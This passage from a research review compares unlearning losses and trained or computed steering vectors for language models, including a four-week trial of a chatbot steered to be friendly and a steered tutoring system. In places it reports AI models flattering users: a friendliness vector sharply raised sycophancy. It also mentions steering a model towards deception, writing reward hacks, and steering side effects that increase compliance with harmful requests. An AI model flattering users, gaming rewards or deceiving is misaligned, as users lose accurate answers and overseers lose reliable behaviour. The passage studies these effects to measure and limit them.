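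The two terms are still hard to balance. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that gradient-ascent methods are sensitive to the learning rate. It describes NGDiff, which normalises the two gradients before combining them so that the weights control the trade-off regardless of the gradients' sizes. Normalising the gradients would also make a three-way test of steering vectors fairer, since neither loss could dominate merely because its gradient was larger.

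### Three versions of one unlearning loss

*Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises NPO because it "lacks an explicit positive preference signal". Mekala and colleagues had already proposed a method, AltPO, that supplies one for the forgotten questions themselves. A language model writes plausible but false alternative answers to each question, and a DPO loss then treats the alternatives as the desired completions and the original answer as the undesired one. Their experiments come closest to a clean test of training on both sides against training on one. They also tested the promoting part alone, and repeated the experiment with cross-entropy for promotion and gradient ascent for suppression.

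The table shows results for forgetting 10% of the authors with Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Loss on the questions to forget | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| suppression only (NPO) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| promotion only, DPO-style | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| both (AltPO) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| promotion only, cross-entropy | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| both, cross-entropy and gradient ascent | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

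With the DPO-style losses, only the combination (AltPO) scored well on every measure. Suppression alone (NPO) passed the forgetting test but often produced nonsense, while promotion alone produced sensible answers but failed the test. The size of AltPO's advantage over NPO is uncertain because the paper gives NPO's score for sensible answers as 0.52 in this comparison but 0.20 in its main results. Both are well below AltPO's score.

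The last two rows show that adding a second side can also do harm. Gradient ascent raised forget quality above 0.05, but it cut the score for sensible answers from 0.87 to 0.49. The effect of combining the two sides therefore depends on whether the suppression term fades. Mekala and colleagues didn't test unlikelihood, whose suppression term does fade.

The experiment meets much of the standard. All versions started from the same model and were trained to forget the same questions, and Mekala and colleagues searched for good settings for each method. They matched the amount of training by making two passes over five alternative answers instead of ten passes over the original answer. But the suppression-only version included a retain loss, so it wasn't purely suppressive. All the versions also changed the model's weights instead of training a single vector.

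The measure of forgetting, forget quality, also puts promotion at a disadvantage. It compares the probability of the original answer with the probabilities of altered, wrong versions. If training could adjust each answer's probability freely, promoting one alternative would lower the probabilities of the original and all other wrong answers by the same proportion. Their relative probabilities would not change, so forget quality could stay near zero even if the model hardly ever wrote the original answer. This matters for privacy, because traces of the original remain in the probabilities, but it matters less for steering an agent that only needs to stop writing hacks.

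The choice of desired completions also mattered. When these were "I don't know" and similar replies instead of specific alternatives, training on both sides scored only 0.65 for sensible answers and 0.37 for forget quality. With one alternative per question instead of five, forget quality was 0.06, which barely passed. A developer who trains on both sides still has to choose the desired completions carefully, as Meek and colleagues found when they reworded their six sentences.

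### Correct and incorrect solutions

Reinforcement learning on maths problems offers another three-way comparison. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training promotes the correct solutions and suppresses the wrong ones. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models on correct solutions only, on wrong solutions only, and on both.

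Training on both gave the best results, but the one-sided versions failed in different ways:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved with either side alone, though less than with both.
- A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either side alone and improved steadily only with both.
- Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without reasoning when it trained only on correct solutions. When it trained only on wrong ones, it made no steady progress and eventually wrote garbled text.

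Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to suppression repeatedly moving probability from likely tokens to others, including irrelevant ones. Over a long run, this can be consistent with the squeeze effect, in which the leading alternative gains most. The leading alternative gains first, but if it also leads to wrong answers, training suppresses it too, and so on until mainly nonsense remains. A steering vector trained on a fixed set of undesired completions wouldn't go through this cycle, because its training doesn't penalise what the model writes instead.

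The comparison is also not fully controlled, because the models generate their own training solutions and the three versions soon learn from different data. The results for suppression alone are disputed. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reported that suppression alone consistently raises the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts. Tang and colleagues found that, with 32 attempts, it at best matched two-sided training on this measure, and only on Qwen2.5-7B-Math. On the distilled model, however, suppression alone did better than promotion alone on new problems, though worse on the training problems.

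Tang and colleagues also varied the weights on correct and wrong solutions when training Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Doubling the weight on correct solutions had about the same effect as halving the weight on wrong ones, so the ratio mattered more than the absolute weights. The model did best on new problems when correct solutions had half the weight of wrong ones. More weight on correct solutions sped up training but made the model's solutions less varied, while too much weight on wrong ones slowed learning.

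## Do trained interventions hold up on new inputs and in use?

A vector that does well on a benchmark can still fail on new inputs. For example, Meek and colleagues' anti-cheating vector worked only partly when they moved it from programming to prose. In two projects, people used systems steered with vectors trained on output probabilities, one a friendly chatbot and the other a tutor.

### A chatbot that seeks relationships

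In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied how people respond to chatbots that act like friends. To adjust a chatbot's friendliness in small steps, they trained a vector with the preference loss BiPO. Adding the vector makes the chatbot joke, express emotions and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it makes the chatbot cold and formal.

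Language models wrote the training data, which paired a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. Kirk and colleagues used 15,896 pairs for training and kept 245 for testing. Many pairs came from longer conversations, which the team continued from both the warm and the cold reply so that the vector would work whatever the earlier tone.

They trained 32 vectors on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, varying the layer and the length of training. To choose one, they first tried steering factors from −20 to 20 and found that the text was stable only between −2 and 2. GPT-4o then rated and ranked replies generated within that range. They chose a vector for layer 31 of the larger model because it best combined a steep rise in friendliness with a small loss of coherence. The search used 1.2 million scores, so the results show what a carefully selected vector can do rather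 than what BiPO training usually produces.

In one test, 297 people talked to the steered chatbot and rated it. Their ratings of its friendliness rose linearly with the steering factor, and coherence showed no significant trend at factors between −1 and 1. On most of 12 standard benchmarks, scores in that range stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's, but they fell further at −1.5 and 1.5. The linear rise in friendliness ratings is consistent with the nearly linear response to weak steering that Xu and colleagues found.

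Kirk and colleagues also argue that the vector gives finer control than prompts. Increasing the steering factor by one raised friendliness by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, while an equivalent change in the prompt raised it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. But the vector's steeper slope means it has a wider range, not finer steps, and the comparison mixes different models.

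Better evidence for the vector comes from a test in which simulated users asked for a different style in the middle of a conversation. The steered chatbot's score moved by less than 0.25 points, while the prompted models' scores moved by about 4. The test used factors of −1.5 and 1.5, which are stronger than any in the main experiments, so milder settings may be easier to override.

### What four weeks of conversation showed

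In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five steering factors from −1 to 1. The table compares people who had a positive factor with those who had a negative one.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
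| found it likeable | +5.4 |
| found it helpful | +0.2 |
| felt understood by it | +10.3 |
| felt sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| saw it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| believed that AI systems are conscious | +4.9 |

All the differences except the one for helpfulness are statistically significant. The friendly chatbot's lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week grew over the month, and it grew faster among people with the friendlier versions. Friendliness had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

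The chatbot's behaviour changed linearly with the steering factor, but people's engagement and attachment peaked at a factor of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Coherence hardly changed over this range, so it probably doesn't explain the drop. People may dislike a chatbot that claims too much closeness. A developer therefore can't choose the steering factor only by measuring how strongly the text shows the trait.

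Kirk and colleagues' vector also had an unintended effect on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model's score on a sycophancy benchmark rose from 36.9% at a factor of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

### Steering a tutor towards a teaching move

*PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains vectors for seven tutoring moves, such as giving a hint, stating the answer, judging the student's answer or asking how confident the student feels. A hint has no natural opposite to serve as the undesired completion, so the method uses mistakes from the model being steered, Qwen3.5-9B. In each of five rounds, the model writes replies with the current vectors added, and a larger model labels the move in each reply and filters out irrelevant or garbled text. Training then treats replies with the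 intended move as desired completions and replies with other moves as undesired.

The loss for one pair is

−w · log σ(βΔ) + 0.008 · (average squared length of the vectors),

where Δ is the same margin as in DPO and β is 0.1. The weight w is larger for moves that the model often confuses with the intended one. Each move has 12 vectors, one for every second layer from 6 to 28, and training updates them together.

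The second term penalizes long vectors. If all 12 vectors grow from zero to a length of 6, the term adds 0.008 × 36 = 0.29 to the loss. With w = 1, the preference term falls by that much when the margin reaches about 7 nats, so growing to that length lowers the total loss only if it produces at least that margin. The software also caps each vector's length at 6, but only during training. The steering factor later multiplies the finished vectors, so at a factor of 2, a vector can still add a change of length 12.

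Fawzi and colleagues measured the hit rate, the share of replies that make the intended move, over a range of steering factors. Hit rates generally rose to a peak at factors between 1 and 2, then fell. Relevance and fluency stayed close to their unsteered levels at moderate factors but dropped sharply above 2, which fits the usual trade-off between steering strength and text quality. The best factor also depended on the move. In one test, the vector for judging an answer had a hit rate of only 48% at a factor of 1 and 72% at 1.5, while four of the other moves were above 95% at 1.5.

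The table shows results at a factor of 1.5. None of these conversations were used to train the vectors, but the training data included other conversations from the first two datasets and none from the third. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible share of replies that pass all the checks, calculated from the other three columns.

| Dataset | Hit rate | Relevant | Fluent | All three |
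|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvoLearn (school earth science) | 88.2% | 96.2% | 93.8% | 78–88% |
| MathDial (school maths) | 88.9% | 75.0% | 87.9% | 52–75% |
| StudyChat (university AI course) | 80.6% | 75.2% | 86.8% | 43–75% |

The hit rate fell by only about eight points on the unfamiliar dataset, which is good evidence that the vectors carry over to a new subject and older students. Relevance is a bigger concern, because a quarter of replies on two of the datasets failed even though the judge only required them to stay on the same problem or topic. Unfamiliar data can't be the main reason, because relevance was just as low on MathDial.

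Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judged the replies both in training and in the final test, so training could have fitted the vectors to that model's particular habits as a judge. Fawzi and colleagues compared its labels with those of two people on 160 replies and found close agreement, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The vectors also worked on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a version of the model not trained as a chat assistant. Hit rates were above 90% for five moves, 86% for judging an answer and 64% for hints. For hints and questions about confidence, Fawzi and colleagues used the factors that worked better in this test, so these results may be somewhat optimistic. Because the two models share an architecture and most of their training, the test provides little evidence that the vectors would transfer to an unrelated model.

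### What made the tutor vectors work

Fawzi and colleagues also trained vectors with a loss modelled on BiPO, using all the pairs that PIVOT had collected and the same number of training steps. PIVOT's vectors had higher hit rates for every move. They attribute this to PIVOT's repeated rounds, in which training keeps correcting the current vectors' mistakes. However, they compared the two methods only at a factor of 1.5, and the BiPO-style vectors might have done better at a different strength.

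A similar problem affects their comparison of 12 layers with one. For a fair comparison, they scaled up a single vector at layer 20 to match the combined length of the 12 vectors. If all the vectors are equally long, this requires a factor of at least 5, which may be enough by itself to spoil the text. The results of removing vectors are more convincing. Removing those from layers 6 to 12 lowered the hit rate for six of the seven moves, while removing those from layers 22 to 28 did not lower it for any. Many of the earlier experiments steered only near the middle of the model, so they may have missed useful effects in earlier layers.

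Fawzi and colleagues also tested combining vectors after training. They applied the vector for judging an answer at a factor of 1 and subtracted 0.3 times the vectors for the four moves that the model most often made instead. This raised the hit rate from 48% to 73%. Raising the factor to 1.5 had almost the same effect, so subtracting the other vectors may have no advantage over steering more strongly.

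Thirty teachers used sliders to steer the tutor in conversations with a simulated maths student. Of these, 22 preferred the steered conversation, 3 preferred an unsteered one and 5 had no preference. Some of this preference may come from the teachers being able to adjust the sliders and regenerate the steered conversation until they were satisfied, while the unsteered one was a single attempt. They rated the sliders' effects as fairly clear, at 3.8 out of 5. The study did not measure whether students learn more.

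### Why some behaviours resist steering

A steering vector that works on average can still have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis also released as a paper in 2026, Braun (2025) counted such cases for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-chat. He used difference-in-means vectors, which are computed from activations rather than trained. Each test question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. On average, steering raised the first answer's logit relative to the second's, but it lowered it on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

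Two properties of the activations predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is how consistently the activations for the two answers differ in the same direction across examples. Suppose they differ by (3, 1) in one example and by (3, −1) in another. The steering vector is the average, (3, 0), which points in nearly the same direction as both. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which is much shorter and nearly at right angles to both. Behaviours with such inconsistent differences were harder to steer, and steering backfired on more of their questions.

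The other predictor is how well the vector's direction separates activations for the two answers. Braun measured this by dividing the distance between the two groups' average projections by the typical spread within a group. If the averages are 3 apart, a spread of 1 gives a result of 3 and the groups hardly overlap, while a spread of 3 gives a result of 1 and they overlap heavily.

He also tried directions fitted by standard classifiers, which separated the groups almost completely even for behaviours that steered badly. This doesn't show that the model represents those behaviours clearly. The classifiers were fitted to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and when each example has more numbers than there are examples, a classifier can almost always separate its training examples, even if their labels are random.

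Braun computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but the same behaviours remained hard to steer. Braun concludes that the difficulty lies in how the model represents a behaviour, which a single direction may not capture. He expects the same difficulty with BiPO vectors because they are also fixed, but he did not test any. Training a vector on outputs could help, because it can move the vector away from an unhelpful average. The two applications above can't settle this, because their main results are averaged over inputs and do not count those on which steering backfired.

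*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures by their likely cause. In the most common type, 30% to 90% of failures, the activation lies on the side opposite to where the vector points. The paper concludes that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt, but the activation may simply start far from the target. In another 10% to 27% of failures, the model is so sensitive to small disturbances at the chosen layer that steering has almost no useful effect. Both problems depend on the prompt and the layer, so they could affect both trained and computed vectors.

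### Fifty behaviours compared

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested a wider range of behaviours, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. They also computed their vectors from activations, at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the intended behaviour. As with PIVOT, these scores peaked at moderate steering strengths, while coherence and relevance kept falling as strength increased. The table compares average scores, out of 100, for steering and for prompting the same model with a description of the behaviour.

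| Behaviours | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| social types, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen general tendencies but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. Their other results fit this poorly, because when they varied the steering strength, social types and formatting reached the highest scores and personality traits peaked lower. The limit may also be specific to computed vectors, since Subramani and colleagues trained vectors that could each make a model produce a specific sentence.

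Unlike Braun, Bas and Novak found that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict success (r = −0.05). The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured both separation and success differently. Braun divided the distance between the groups by their spread, and measured how much steering changed the model's choice between two answers. Bas and Novak used the raw difference and scored the steered text itself, so a behaviour that the model already shows without steering could count as a success.

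For the vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples worked at higher strengths before the text collapsed. The same may hold for trained vectors, but these experiments did not include any.

### What to check before use

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) report that vectors computed from activations can make a model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the vectors are for behaviours that seem unrelated to safety. Training on output probabilities gives no general protection against such side effects, because the loss covers only the completions in the training data. For example, sycophancy rose with the trained friendliness vector.

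Before using a vector, a developer should therefore compare the steered and unsteered models on harmful requests, on harmless requests that the model might wrongly refuse, and on sycophancy. These tests should use the exact strength and sign the developer plans to use, since subtracting a vector can have different side effects from adding it. If users can combine vectors, as the teachers did, the developer should test the combinations too.

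The developer should also test on inputs from a source not used for training or for choosing the steering strength, and include conversations as long as those expected in use. It helps to record, for each input, whether steering moved the behaviour in the intended direction and whether the answer stayed relevant and correct. The average for each check can look good even if many answers fail at least one, as the tutor results show.
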